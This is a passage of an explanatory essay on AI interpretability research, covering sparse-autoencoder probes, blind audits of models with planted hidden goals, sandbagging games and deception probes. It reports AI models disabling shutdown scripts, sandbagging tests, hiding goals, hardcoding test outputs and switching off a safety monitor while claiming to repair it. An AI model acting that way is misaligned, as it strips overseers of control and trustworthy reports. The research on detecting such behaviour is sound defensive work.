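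Other senior researchers have doubted that the goal can be reached. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, said in October 2024 that, for fundamental reasons, he did not expect people ever to interpret what happens inside neural networks, though they might find interesting clues (Xataka, *El miedo a la IA nace de nuestra incapacidad*). He put more hope in AI that reaches its answers through steps people can follow. Chris Olah has suggested that much of what networks contain may be like dark matter, which nobody can observe directly.

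### How far the scores are from a guarantee

Cammarata's figures show how much a small unexplained share can matter. A language model with a million neurons has two million poles, so if 2 to 4 per cent are unexplained, that is 40,000 to 80,000 poles. If a behaviour involves 50 poles and researchers have an independent 97 per cent chance of understanding each one, they will understand all 50 only about 22 per cent of the time.

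Cammarata would dispute the independence. He compares a network to a crossword, in which every answer makes its neighbours easier to find, and thinks that understanding the whole may be easier than understanding only the parts people care about. "Deception", for instance, may consist of many smaller mechanisms that nobody would think to look for in advance. If he is right, the last few per cent of a network could take less time to explain than the first. He also suggests, though he calls this highly speculative, that studying neurons and circuits directly might be most of what the field needs. Faster progress would still not address Nanda's worry that neurons which are harmless separately could be dangerous in combination.

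Loss recovered, circuit size and the share of neurons with a single function are all averages or counts over chosen examples, so none of them limits how badly an explanation can fail on an untested input. A rise from 90 to 99 per cent would not set such a limit either, but it would give researchers more places to look and better guesses about what they find there, just as the bracket circuit led them to a fault they could confirm.

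Gao's fully interpretable GPT-1 would at least let researchers test directly whether a complete explanation of a model is enough to reveal a hidden fault. One team could plant a fault in the model, and another could look for it using an explanation that is complete by the strictest available standard.

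## Controlled comparisons with simpler methods

An incomplete explanation of a network may still be useful. Researchers can test this by building a tool from the explanation and measuring whether it does better than a simpler method on a specific task. Stephen Casper called for such comparisons in 2023. In early 2025, several groups made them for sparse autoencoders, which had taken up much of the field's effort, and found that the autoencoders mostly did worse than the simpler methods.

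### Spotting harmful requests

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. It was hard to tell how well the autoencoders worked, because nobody has a list of a model's true concepts to check the features against. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on the team reported a test that needs no such list. They examined whether the features would help a classifier detect harmful intent in users' messages to a chatbot, including requests unlike any in the classifier's training data.

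They had reason to expect success. An ordinary linear probe can use every number in the activations, so it can pick up accidental patterns in the training data. If the harmful examples happen to be shorter, the probe may partly learn to detect short texts. A probe that can use only a few features, each standing for one concept, has fewer ways to make such mistakes and might work better on unfamiliar data.

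The researchers trained both kinds of probe on about 4,000 prompts, using activations from Google's openly available model Gemma 2. They disguised some harmful prompts with jailbreaks, such as asking the model to play a character. They also made some harmless prompts look dangerous, for example by asking only how many words a harmful request contained. The final test used 3,850 prompts from other collections, including jailbreaks that were not in the training data and new harmless tasks, such as repeating a dangerous text in capital letters.

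The ordinary probes were nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. A probe that used a single feature could not separate even the training examples. A probe with about 20 features could, and it also handled new prompts of the same kind. But it did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar prompts, where the researchers had hoped the features would help. Training the autoencoder further on chatbot conversations closed only about half of the gap.

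One reason seems to be that the autoencoder left some of the information about harmful intent in the reconstruction error. When the researchers trained an ordinary probe on the autoencoder's reconstructions of the activations, it also did significantly worse on unfamiliar prompts.

### Adding a tool to the toolbox

A single task might happen to suit one method, so in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a headline had run on a front page or whether an athlete played basketball. They imagined a researcher who has five standard methods and picks whichever does best on practice data, then added autoencoder probes to the options.

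With plenty of balanced data, this researcher would have picked an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average score on the final test would have fallen slightly. Adding an option can lower the final score because a method sometimes scores best on the practice data by luck.

Kantamneni and colleagues made the tasks harder, since a short list of meaningful concepts should help most when data is poor. They cut the training examples to as few as two, made one answer much rarer than the other, or replaced up to half of the correct labels with wrong ones. The autoencoder probes did not meaningfully improve average performance under any of these conditions. In eight tasks where the test examples differed from the training examples, the autoencoder probes often did worse than an ordinary probe.

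One of those eight tasks was to detect the phrase "living room". The researchers scored each classifier by the chance that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. One feature, which an AI model had labelled "mentions of living rooms", scored 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 on their French translations. It responded mainly to the English phrase and not at all to the French one. The label accurately described the texts it was based on, but a person who read it would have expected the feature to work in French too.

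The study also shows how much a result can depend on the baseline. Researchers at Anthropic had earlier reported a small advantage for autoencoder probes on one dataset. Their probes used each feature's highest activation anywhere in the prompt, while Kantamneni and colleagues had used only the activations at the last word. When Kantamneni and colleagues switched to the highest activation on their own tasks, autoencoder probes beat the baselines 19.6 per cent of the time, up from 2.2 per cent. This fell to 8.7 per cent when they also let the baseline use the whole prompt, by learning which words to weight most heavily.

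This happened repeatedly. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that promising results initially misled the researchers, who "really wanted SAEs to win", and that the gains disappeared once they looked hard for a strong baseline. Neel Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan worked on both this study and DeepMind's, so the two are not fully independent, but the studies used different tasks and reached the same result.

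### Steering against asking

Researchers can also use autoencoder features to change a model's behaviour, as the Golden Gate Bridge version of Claude showed. *AxBench* (2025), by Zhengxuan Wu, Christopher Potts and colleagues, compares ways of doing this. A model has to follow an ordinary instruction, such as "Write a poem", while bringing in a given concept, such as baseball. Researchers can hold the autoencoder's baseball feature at a high value while the model writes, tell the model in the prompt to mention baseball, or fine-tune the model, which means training it further on suitable examples.

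Another AI model gives each answer 0, 1 or 2 for fluency (*F*), for following the instruction (*I*) and for including the concept (*C*). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/*F* + 1/*I* + 1/*C*)

A fluent poem with only a forced mention of baseball might get ratings of 2, 2 and 1, for an overall score of 1.5. If any of the three ratings is zero, the overall score is also zero, so a method scores zero if it adds so much baseball that the poem stops making sense.

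Prompting did much better than the autoencoders, and fine-tuning also beat them. Prompting is therefore the better choice for someone who wants a poem about baseball. The result matters less for safety, because prompting works on models that developers have trained to follow instructions, and a model with a hidden goal might ignore an instruction to drop it.

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) partly reversed the result. They suspected that the features had done badly because researchers had chosen and labelled them badly. *AxBench* had relied on labels written by AI models. Jørgensen and Hansen instead used posts from 11 Stack Exchange question-and-answer forums, where users tag their posts by topic. They looked for features that were active in posts with a given tag and much less active elsewhere, and kept only the best matches. They also tuned the steering strength separately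 for each feature.

Features chosen in this way came close to the score that *AxBench* had reported for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes little compute, and matched it on several forums. They still scored lower than prompting. The comparison with LoRA is also not quite even, because Jørgensen and Hansen took its score from the earlier study, which used different concepts. Prompting scored higher on the new concepts, perhaps because they were simpler, and LoRA might have too.

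The new method also required people to supply labels, whereas part of the appeal of autoencoders was that they were supposed to find concepts without labelled examples. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering with features as "*controlled* damage" to a model and do not recommend it for products. They see more value in using it to check labels. If turning up a feature makes a model write about baseball, the label "baseball" probably reflects more than the particular texts researchers looked at.

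### Finding what nobody was looking for

Sparse autoencoders did better when researchers did not know what to look for. While preparing their test, Smith and colleagues noticed from the autoencoder's features that their harmful and harmless prompts differed in irrelevant ways, such as whether they ended in brackets. A probe could have scored well by detecting the brackets, so they cleaned up the data. The cleanup slightly favoured the ordinary probes, which might otherwise have learned to detect these differences instead of harmfulness.

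Kantamneni and colleagues found something similar in a dataset of texts by people and by ChatGPT. The autoencoder feature that best separated the two responded mainly to punctuation. When they checked, the AI texts were more likely to end in a full stop and the human ones in a space. They could have learned this without an autoencoder, because an ordinary probe also responded most strongly to punctuation when they ran it on other text. But the feature was easy to inspect because people had already built tools for browsing features.

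In other cases, researchers have made discoveries by examining a model's features. Javier Ferrando and Oscar Obeso were using autoencoders to study why models make things up when they came across features that seemed to be active only for people and things the model knew facts about. Steering with these features could make the model invent an answer when it would otherwise have admitted ignorance, or claim not to know something simple. Google DeepMind's team also cites Jiang and colleagues, who ran answers from several chatbots through openly available models, examined the features, and found that Grok-4 was unusually cautious compared with the others.

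These examples support only the most modest claim for interpretability, that it can suggest hypotheses. The evidence for the value of autoencoders here is a list of successes. Nobody has shown how often autoencoders suggest something true and important that a patient reader of the same texts would have missed.

### What DeepMind's team concluded

After the harmful-intent test, DeepMind's team made sparse autoencoders a lower priority. Smith and colleagues still expected them to help in investigating puzzling behaviour, but no longer expected a little more work on them to make models easy to interpret. They also suspected that the field had invested too much in the method. The ordinary probes had worked better than they expected, and they thought developers could already use these probes as monitors that take little compute to run.

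Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, thought the experiment tested a theory about classifiers more than it tested autoencoders. He argued that even if an autoencoder split a model's activations perfectly into concepts, a probe limited to a few of them might not handle unfamiliar data any better. Kantamneni and colleagues concede something similar about their own study, since even a model's true concepts might give a probe only a mild advantage.

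Another commenter pointed out that the model's idea of harm may differ from the researchers'. A model might have a concept of "requests I should refuse", which overlaps with harmful intent without matching it. An autoencoder that found the model's concept would then score lower for being faithful to the model. Predicting whether the model will refuse might be a fairer test.

Marks prefers tasks in which people use what the features mean. In one of his experiments, a classifier that predicted people's professions from their biographies had learned to rely on gender. The researchers identified and removed the features related to gender, without needing labelled examples that separated gender from profession. Someone later found that deleting gendered words from the biographies also worked well. Marks accepted that the task had been easier than he thought, and became less confident that his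 method would work on harder ones.

He doesn't count a probe as interpretability if people use it only as a classifier and never ask what it has found. He therefore concluded that when such a probe beats an autoencoder, the result weighs against the need for his own field of interpretability in general, not just against autoencoders.

Nanda replied that more than one experiment had changed his mind. Several attempts at practical tasks had failed, autoencoders had proved to have many flaws, and most of the successes seemed niche or contrived. He would have accepted a slightly worse result, but he concluded from the large gap that the features did not include the concept he needed, whatever the reason. This is a sound basis for deciding what a team should work on next, although badly chosen tasks would have produced much the same string of failures.

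### The pragmatic approach

In December 2025 the Google DeepMind team set out a wider change of direction in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, advising researchers to stop measuring progress by how completely they can explain a network. The team had spent months improving its autoencoders' reconstruction scores, though nobody knew how small the error had to be or what reducing it would let people do.

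A project should instead begin with a theory of change (also called a theory of impact). The broad aim is for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, to turn out well. Researchers then derive a "North Star", an intermediate goal toward that aim. Because this goal usually concerns future models, they choose a proxy task that they can attempt on current models.

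One project that the team supervised hoped to control what models learn in training. Training data sometimes contains misleading clues that nobody can remove, such as hints from which a clever model could infer that it is being trained. The intermediate goal was to stop models from learning from such clues. For the proxy task, the researchers put a misleading clue in every training example and tried to keep the model from relying on it without changing the data further. After several methods failed, they succeeded by removing the directions for unwanted concepts from the model's activations during training.

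The team still suggests following curiosity freely for a limited period, ideally about two weeks, and then looking for a task that would show whether the discovery is real. The task may be as simple as predicting what a particular change to the model will do. Jack Lindsey, who leads a team at Anthropic, finds such tasks useful at the end of a project but not much help along the way. His work on steering a model against evaluation awareness began because somebody wondered what would happen.

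#### Trying the simplest method first

The team wants researchers to try simple methods before elaborate ones, whatever the task. Its main example is a test in which Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems on a computer and learned that the computer would shut down before the model had finished. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script, which looked like self-preservation.

The researchers read Gemini's written reasoning and saw that it was confused because it could not both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. When they told it clearly that the shutdown took priority, it always complied. They ended their investigation there, without looking inside the model. Another organisation, Palisade, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with the clearer instruction, so the explanation for Gemini does not cover every model that resists shutdown.

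#### The premises behind it

The argument depends mainly on two premises. The first is that research should pay off within about ten years. The team gives extra weight to the chance that AGI will arrive in two to five years, because work that takes longer could come too late. The second is that researchers make faster progress when they regularly find out whether they are right. This premise matters more, since the team would recommend much the same approach if AGI were 20 years away.

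Someone could accept the first premise and still reject the second. Leo Gao also wants feedback, but from increasingly strict tests of whether an explanation is complete. The DeepMind team replies that people should judge full reverse engineering by what it lets them do, as they would any other method. The team doesn't want this work to stop, and describes it as one bet among several. It is arguing about where an additional researcher would do the most good, and admits that it's hard to tell how many people already work on full reverse engineering.

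### Objections to scoring by tasks

#### A good score on the wrong thing

When people try hard to improve a measure, it often stops measuring what they care about. Google DeepMind's team concedes that this could happen to proxy tasks. It imagines a lie detector that catches a lie only when it comes with a thought like "I should lie now". The detector could score very well on a set of clumsy lies and miss every strategic one.

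The team recommends continuing to look for ways that success on the task could fail to mean success at the goal, testing on different data, and replacing tasks that no longer serve their purpose. This is sensible, but it leaves researchers without a way to recognize when a task needs replacing. They can't compare success on the task with success at the goal, because the goal concerns models that don't exist yet. A proxy task can usefully show that a method fails today, but it gives much weaker evidence that the method will work on a more capable model that behaves differently.

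#### Understanding and moving a number

*The pragmatic interpretability trap* (2026) describes two ways to score interpretability work, by how much it shows about how a model works or by how much it improves a chosen result. The post predicts that the second will replace the first in practice, because a better number is easier to recognise than a better understanding. Its example is Anthropic's natural language autoencoders of May 2026, in which one AI model describes another's activations in words. Anthropic warned that nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a description, and that the describing model might report thoughts that are not there. Such a tool could help with a task without giving its user a checkable account of the model.

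DeepMind's team had already partly answered this. Researchers can test their understanding with a proxy task, such as finding the smallest change to a prompt that stops a model from deceiving someone. They are unlikely to find it if they have misunderstood why the model was deceptive. Such tasks work for explanations that soon yield predictions about behaviour, but they help less with discoveries that nobody can yet use.

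Academic incentives currently seem to work against such comparisons. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues complain that journals and conferences accept interpretability papers just for presenting a new method, while reviewers may dismiss practical work as mere engineering. They want practical methods to beat prompting and fine-tuning, but they also defend exploratory research that leads to no immediate action. One can agree with the warning about scoreboards and still think the field has too few comparisons.

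#### What counts as a concrete task

Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, supports practical tests but thinks researchers define them too loosely. *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory* lists what a well-defined task needs. Suppose auditors must decide whether a model trained on toxic comments. The experimenter must specify the possible facts (it did or it didn't), the choices (flag the model or don't), what the auditors get to see, and how many points each choice earns in each case. The experimenter also needs to know how the evidence relates to the truth, including how common toxic training is.

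These details determine what a result means. If 90 per cent of the models are clean, an auditor who calls every model clean without looking is right 90 per cent of the time. Suppose the evidence is so weak that even an ideal reasoner would be right only 92 per cent of the time. A perfect explanation could then add just two points, so a disappointing result would mostly reflect the task rather than the explanation. Hullman also criticises studies that tell people to aim for one thing and then score them on another.

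Hullman's complaint applies more to experiments with human auditors than to comparisons between probes. In DeepMind's test, the labels and the score were clear, and the ordinary probe's nearly perfect result showed that the activations contained enough information, so the difficulty of the task doesn't explain the autoencoder probes' weaker results. But proposals such as "find out why the model misbehaved" don't specify most of the items on Hullman's list, and two teams could both claim success after doing quite different things.

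#### Whether small improvements add up

Full reverse engineering was a plan that could transform the outlook for AI safety. If it worked, developers might know that a model was honest, or be able to replace its goal. Critics of the pragmatic approach think it includes no comparable plan and offers only tools that make existing safety methods somewhat better.

The Google DeepMind team accepts much of this description. In a companion essay, *How Can Interpretability Researchers Help AGI Go Well?*, the team says that interpretability is good at producing insights but weak at giving complete or precise explanations, so it chooses plans that don't need complete ones. For example, if a model put a security hole in important code, researchers could investigate whether it was scheming or confused. They would need evidence about that one event, not proof that the model would never scheme. Other plans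 include building monitors that use little compute and showing safety researchers what their training methods have changed in a model.

In the comments on Google DeepMind's first essay, Richard Ngo repeated his earlier argument that nobody can plan a breakthrough, and added that he prefers approaches that would let people know in advance that a system is safe. He thinks that what he calls engineering approaches might reduce the danger, but only with luck, and that some could make things worse. Rohin Shah answered that most progress comes from gradual improvements. He thinks that several current methods, such as monitoring a model's written reasoning, could prevent a catastrophe, even if nobody can be sure beforehand that they will.

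Ngo is asking for assurance, while Shah is asking for lower risk. Modest tools could halve the chance of disaster and still not support a confident claim that a particular model is safe. Shah has the better argument about where most improvements come from. But a developer who must justify releasing a model needs something closer to the assurance Ngo wants, which the pragmatic approach does not promise.

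### Training an AI to do the explaining

*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (December 2025) takes a position between Gao's and the DeepMind team's. Its author co-wrote *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) at the research organisation Transluce. The author thinks that the pragmatic approach neglects how networks build complicated ideas from simpler ones, and that the ambitious approach is indirect and may be impossible. The author instead recommends that people train an AI assistant to understand the model for them.

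Researchers have to train an assistant on a task that it can do well only by learning something about the model's insides, such as predicting the effect of switching off certain neurons. The assistant should then improve with more data and computing power, as AI models generally do. Researchers also have to get its knowledge into a form that people can use.

The system that Huang and colleagues built has two parts. The first reduces a model's activations to a short list of active concepts. The second uses only this list to predict what the model will do. After training on a large amount of web text, the second part learns to answer people's questions about the model. People can inspect the list, which is the second part's only source of information about the activations.

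This gives the ambitious side an interpreter whose training pushes it to learn as much as possible, and it gives the pragmatic side answers that people can often check. However, the two parts learn together, so they could turn the list into a private code by hiding information in the exact strengths of the concepts, a problem Nanda also feared with autoencoders. The author suggests rewarding the assistant for how well people do with its answers. This might help, but only with questions whose answers somebody can check.

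### What a lost comparison leaves open

An ordinary probe is the better choice for a developer who needs to detect harmful requests this year. The comparisons support this well, and anyone who recommends an autoencoder for a similar job has the burden of proof. They are weaker evidence about what later autoencoders could do. Kantamneni and colleagues tested eight designs from 2023 and 2024 and found that the newer ones did slightly better, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. Better reconstruction scores alone are therefore a poor reason to expect better results on practical tasks.

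An interpretability tool can also lose to a simpler method because of how people use it. Jørgensen and Hansen got much better steering mainly by choosing and labelling features differently, without inventing a new kind of autoencoder. DeepMind's team admits that it is extremely hard to tell a fundamental flaw from one that somebody will fix.

The tasks also favoured the baselines. Researchers need labelled examples to score the methods they compare, and anyone who has thousands of labelled examples can train an ordinary probe on them. Nobody has thousands of confirmed examples of a powerful model secretly working against its developers. If autoencoders have an advantage, it is most likely to appear in cases like this, where people have few examples or don't know what they are looking for. So far this is only a reason to run a different kind of test, in which one group knows what is wrong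 with a model and another has to find out.

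## Blind audits of models with planted hidden goals

In an auditing game, one team trains a model to have a secret aim or habit, and another team has to find it without knowing what it is. This is the most direct test of auditing as a way to make AI safe. Neel Nanda hoped auditing would let developers check a model for deception, while Charbel-Raphaël Segerie thought such auditing was out of reach. The team that trained the model can tell whether the auditors missed the planted aim or habit, which nobody can do when auditors find nothing wrong with an ordinary model.

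### One secret aim and four teams

The best-known blind audit comes from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, which Sam Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic published in March 2025. They trained a model to exploit the biases of reward models, the programs that score an AI model's answers during training, and to conceal this goal. A biased reward model might, for example, give extra credit to any answer that ends with a compliment.

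Other researchers later rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available language model. *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes training this copy on invented documents, demonstrations of the behaviour, and pairs of answers meant to discourage it from disclosing its aim. The copy had 52 separate behaviours that served the same goal, so an auditor could notice several odd habits without seeing what they had in common.

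*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams in the original game found the hidden aim. Sparse autoencoders were one of several techniques in the game, and *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that teams identified the aim by inspecting which features were active. This supports the claim that interpretability can help to catch a hidden goal. But the teams also had other techniques and all audited the same model, so their success doesn't show how much the autoencoders contributed or how the teams would do with another model.

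People can't repeat a blind audit once they know the hidden goal, so Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* uses an AI agent as the auditor, which can start afresh as often as researchers like. The agent could chat with the model, search the training data by meaning and use interpretability tools. It found the hidden goal in 13 per cent of attempts, and often failed because it fixed on an early guess. When Anthropic pooled the findings of many agents, the success rate rose to 42 per cent.

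Both the interpretability tools and the data search were key to the agent's success. An outside auditor without the training data could not have used the data search. However, Anthropic had developed the agent on the same game it used for the test, which may have inflated the results. The agent also lost track of long investigations in ways that people don't, so a tool it needed may matter less to a human auditor.

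### Fifty-six models and an automated auditor

Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, to compare tools across many behaviours. Some versions gave Anthropic's researchers nothing but praise, and others subtly favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, with example conversations or with 40,000 invented documents that described it. They then used a weaker or a stronger form of training to stop the model from confessing.

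The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model normally, and the researchers usually gave it one other tool. After each investigation it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them described the planted behaviour. The researchers ran it 16 times for each combination of model and tool set.

The best tools were black-box methods. In text completion, the model continues raw text outside the usual chat format. In user sampling, it writes the user's next message. In prefilling, the auditor writes the beginning of the model's answer. These methods helped only when a second AI model wrote varied prompts for the agent to use with them.

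| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with AI-written prompts | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with AI-written prompts | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with AI-written prompts | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without AI-written prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| Records of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

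The five white-box tools raised average success from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the easiest models, which had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession. On models with the stronger training, the tools lowered average success by nearly four percentage points. On the hardest models, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger training, agents found the behaviour in only 22.2 per cent of runs, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

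Sparse autoencoders did help in one case. With ordinary chat, the agent discovered that a model was biased against AI regulation in only one of 16 runs. With an autoencoder, it succeeded in eight, because features related to regulation and criticism of government led it to ask about AI policy. But with each of two black-box tools, the agent succeeded 15 times on the same model.

Some failures came from the agent more than from the tool. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that only produced the expected test results. An autoencoder gave the agent a good clue by finding features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding. Steering models towards honesty misled the agent because the steered models often produced false confessions. A more capable agent might make better use of the same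 evidence.

#### Whether better tools change the ranking

The poor result for honesty steering depended heavily on how researchers had built the tool. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a version that applies the steering differently and uses new examples to find the honesty direction. On the document-trained models, agents with this version found roughly 83 to 91 per cent of the hidden behaviours, while agents with the original version found 35 to 39 per cent. Text completion had scored 87 and 83 per cent on the same two groups of models in Sheshadri and colleagues' tests. So one white-box tool now performs about as well as the best black-box tool on the easier half of the benchmark. The reported gain does not cover the models that learned from conversations.

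Shenoy and colleagues planted known behaviours in hundreds of models, then trained a small set of additional weights, called an introspection adapter, that makes such models describe what they have learned. In their comparison on AuditBench, agents with the adapter succeeded 59 per cent of the time, against 53 per cent with the next-best tool and 44 per cent with the best white-box tool from earlier work. With the adapter, the copy of Marks's model acknowledged 16 of its 52 behaviours, up from two, but still never mentioned the aim behind them.

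Steering and adapters can both get a model to reveal its hidden goal, but neither explains how the model computes anything. Getting the model to reveal the goal may be all an auditor needs, but it is weak evidence that a network's goals can be read from its internals.

Black-box tools may lead partly because of how researchers make these models. A model trained on 40,000 documents about its secret may well produce similar text when asked to continue a passage. A goal that developed on its own would come with no such documents. *Pando* (2026) examines a related problem using 720 models with planted decision rules. Some explain their decisions truthfully, some give false explanations and some give none. When the explanations are truthful, asking the model works at least as well as any white-box method. A deceptive model would not explain itself truthfully, but most of the white-box methods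 tested on *Pando* failed even with full access to the internals.

### Adding innocent models

Every AuditBench model has a planted behaviour, so an auditor can safely assume there is one to find. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute and its partners, gave auditors a harder task. Sandbagging means deliberately doing worse on a test than one could. The team that made the models trained some of them to sandbag unless a prompt contained a password, and made others as innocent decoys with distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives.

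The auditors received five models, two of which were sandbagging. After 160 person-hours, they had classified only one correctly. They had missed one sandbagger and wrongly flagged the three models that were not sandbagging. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, they found the sandbagger they had missed, but still classified only two of the five correctly.

Reading the models' answers misled the auditors because the decoys looked suspicious. Probes for deception did better than the black-box methods and correctly pointed to one of the sandbaggers, but the decoys' odd habits also triggered them. The most effective method, training a model on a single correct answer to a test question, restored the full abilities of both sandbaggers. It also sometimes improved models that weren't sandbagging, so it was better at removing sandbagging than at proving it.

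An auditing game at Anthropic went much better. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage the company's work and added two that were not saboteurs. One human auditor, helped by an automated agent, correctly classified all five within two hours. The agent had produced about 2,100 test conversations, and some contained flagrant sabotage, such as a model switching off a safety monitor while claiming to repair it.

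The agent's summary exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The rest of its evidence was hard to spot among thousands of conversations, many of which showed some ordinary bad behaviour, until the human auditor read the highest-scoring ones. This success did not involve interpretability. The researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide from an audit, so the result mainly shows that people can catch a saboteur that isn't hiding by looking at its behaviour. Examining the models' internals helped in the sandbagging game, where the models did hide, but it was not enough.

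### Planted faults and natural ones

Both games used faults that researchers had deliberately trained into a model. A fault that arises by accident might be easier to find, since nobody has designed it to fool auditors. It might also be harder to find, because intensive training on one narrow behaviour can leave unusually clear traces in a model's activations, which an accidental fault may lack. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) states that it is unclear whether tools that help find planted behaviours will help as much with natural ones.

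Szablewski and colleagues tested how much the method of planting a quirk affects how easy a model is to read with interpretability tools. They gave small language models harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food or a tendency to mention submarines in military discussions. They used seven training methods and adjusted them so that models with the same quirk displayed it about equally often. With most tools and quirks, the easiest version was still much easier to read than the hardest.

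In one of the seven methods, the researchers mixed the quirk into a stage of the model's original training instead of adding it to a finished model. This was meant to resemble natural development. The resulting models were often among the hardest to interpret, though models that had learned a quirk by imitating another model's answers were usually much harder still. Sparse autoencoders gave so little useful information that the researchers left them out of the main results.

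Planting a hidden goal can also damage a model in ways that make it harder to audit. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) examined 80 of the *Pando* models, each with a hidden rule for decisions such as whether to buy a car. These models had become worse at ordinary conversation, and one that had learned to answer only "yes" or "no" gave no reasons when asked for an explanation. The researchers retrained the models with a less damaging method. The logit lens, which reads a model's half-formed predictions, tended to improve more at revealing the rule in models that recovered more of their general abilities.

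Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in 19 of the models with harmless quirks. These findings are correlations, and the logit lens was only one of nine tools in the *Pando* tests. But they mean that nobody can correct for artificial planting just by subtracting a fixed amount from the auditors' scores, because an unrealistic model may be too easy for one tool and too hard for another.

Auditors can also test their methods on behaviours that nobody planted. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, start from the idea that a model learns a behaviour faster if it already has it. They train the model on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour but let only a small, random share of the trainable weights change. They then calculate

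*R* = score after limited training / score after full training

where the score measures how strongly the model shows the behaviour on new prompts. A high *R* suggests that the behaviour was already there.

Kane and colleagues tried this on a Qwen model that sometimes claims to have run computer code, which it cannot do. Earlier researchers had needed a large search to find prompts that triggered these claims, and that search found none that made the model lash out in anger or recommend hard drugs. When Kane's team let 5 per cent of the trainable weights change, *R* was 0.64 for the false claims and zero for the other two behaviours.

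This is encouraging because the behaviour was natural and the auditors did not need to know what triggers it. But they had to know which behaviour to suspect, and an auditor searching for an unknown goal would have to try many possibilities. Kane and colleagues also did not compare the method with simpler ones in a realistic audit.

### What a clean report is worth

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that 100 out of 1,000 models are deceptive. An audit catches 80 per cent of the deceptive models and wrongly accuses 5 per cent of the honest ones. It therefore passes 20 deceptive models and 855 honest ones. The chance that a model with a clean report is deceptive is

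(0.10 × 0.20) / (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90 × 0.95) ≈ 0.023

or about 2.3 per cent. This is a useful drop from 10 per cent, but it would be a poor basis for trusting a model with anything that could cause a catastrophe. To bring the figure down to 0.1 per cent with the same rate of false alarms, the audit would have to catch about 99.1 per cent of deceptive models.

False alarms are also a problem. Of the 125 models the audit flags, 45 are honest. A developer who knows that more than a third of the flags are wrong may be tempted to dismiss an inconvenient one.

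The remaining risk depends as much on the starting figure of 10 per cent as on the audit. If only 1 per cent of models were deceptive, a clean report from the same audit would leave a risk of about 0.2 per cent. Nobody knows the true share. Auditing games can estimate how often an audit catches deceptive models, but not how common such models are, because the organisers decide how many to include. If an audit caught only 22 per cent of deceptive models, roughly the agents' success rate on the hardest AuditBench models, a clean report would reduce a 10 per cent risk only to about 8 per cent.

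Auditors need many cases to estimate a very high catch rate. The rule for a run of tests without a failure also applies here, so auditors who find the fault in every one of *n* independent cases can be 95 per cent confident that their miss rate is no higher than roughly 3/*n*. They would need about 3,000 cases without a miss to support a catch rate of 99.9 per cent, and about 350 to support the 99.1 per cent in the earlier example.

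The games so far are much smaller. Anthropic's human auditor caught all three saboteurs, but an auditor who misses 63 per cent of saboteurs would still catch all three about one time in 20. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot draw any statistical guarantee from one team of auditors and ten models, five in a practice game and five in the final one.

If an audit found the planted behaviour in all 56 AuditBench models, and the models were independent cases, its miss rate would probably be no higher than about 5 per cent. But the models share one base model and have only 14 behaviours between them. Counting each behaviour as one case raises the limit to about 19 per cent. Running the auditing agent 16 times on each model gives a more precise success rate for that model but adds no new cases.

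A larger benchmark would help only if its faults resembled the ones developers worry about. Testing auditors on three thousand models with a planted love of Italian food could show very precisely how often they miss that trait, but it would provide much weaker evidence about how often they would miss a goal that no one planted, in a model with a reason to hide it.

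## Deception detectors and the difficulty of knowing their error rates

An audit takes hours or weeks, but a deception probe could check every answer a model gives. It needs little extra computing power because it uses activations the model has already produced, and it might catch a lie that leaves no trace in the text. Some probes score very well in tests, but nobody knows how often they would miss the kind of deception that most worries developers, because there is no collection of confirmed cases to test them on.

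### How to build a deception probe

Researchers start by collecting honest and deceptive answers. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) describes a common method, in which one prompt asks the model to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world and another asks it to pretend to be a deceptive one. The same statement, such as one about the blue whale, follows both prompts, so the honest and deceptive answers can't be distinguished by their wording.

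The researchers record the model's activations during each answer, usually at one layer, and average them over the words. They then fit a linear classifier, which takes a weighted sum of the activations, as the toy cat probe did. They fit the weights so that deceptive answers score high and honest ones score low. The same kind of probe beat sparse autoencoders at spotting harmful requests.

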